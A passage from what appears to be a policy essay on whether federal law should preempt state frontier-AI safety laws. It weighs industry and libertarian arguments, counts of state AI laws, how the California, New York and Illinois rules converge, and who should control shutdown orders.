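The best argument for federal control is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. An epidemic started with a model's help would spread beyond California. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence that state offices lack. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks while states handle matters such as fraud and deepfakes.

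Supporters also object to letting one state set rules for everyone. Frazier told a House subcommittee in 2025 that "parochial, unneighborly" state laws could stall AI development. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal framework is worth having only if it preempts state law. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) says that inconsistent definitions and requirements are hardest on small companies, some of which may leave a state if operating there is too difficult.

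Schruers's concern is reasonable for AI laws in general but weak here, because the frontier laws place their heavier duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The best-known cost estimate covers all state AI laws, so it indicates almost nothing about the cost of publishing safety frameworks. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the association expects preemption to save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

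National rules have many precedents. Adam Thierer listed telecommunications, aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety in his testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. But in most of these fields, Congress set up a federal regulator with real powers when it limited the states. The precedents therefore support the FRONTIER Act or the Senate draft much better than they support a moratorium or the executive order.

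### States acting while Congress does not

States usually regulate health and safety in the United States. Sanders (2026) notes in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* that states wrote early standards for household chemicals, buildings and the electrical grid. On this view, a state neglects its job if it waits for Congress, which has debated frontier AI for years without passing a law.

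Separate state laws also produce evidence about which rules work. If New York's 72-hour deadline produces worse reports than California's 15 days, or Illinois's audits find problems that frameworks missed, Congress can copy what works. John Bailey, who compared the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, preferred transparency to prescriptive rules, which soon become outdated as the technology changes. The same reasoning counts against a permanent ceiling on state laws, since a list of things states may never require is also a prescriptive rule.

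The patchwork of state AI laws that critics describe is much smaller than the number of bills suggests. David Sacks has cited 1,200 state AI bills in a single year as evidence that the 50 states are going in different directions, but most bills fail, and many that pass only fund research or set up a committee. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counted 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Commonplace reports that only 33 of them, or 12 percent, regulate how private businesses develop or use AI.

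For frontier models, the three state laws already work much like a national standard, because their main definitions match. In *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), KPMG expects this convergence to create a "de facto" standard in the absence of a federal one. Utah's failed bill used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and a 15-day reporting deadline like California's. Its author, Fiefia, a Republican, plans to bring it back next year.

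This agreement may not last. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California is considering 48-hour reports, state-assigned auditors and shutdown orders, and Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Each addition is defensible, but a developer may eventually face requirements that conflict. Illinois's and California's rules on auditors' documents could already do so.

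Most current differences between state laws are inconvenient, but a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule. A federal minimum standard and a single reporting form that all states accept would suit these differences. Congress has a stronger reason to impose one rule on shutdown orders, since orders from different states could conflict. It could give federal officials the final decision on shutdown orders after a few days, while leaving states free to demand better reports and audits.
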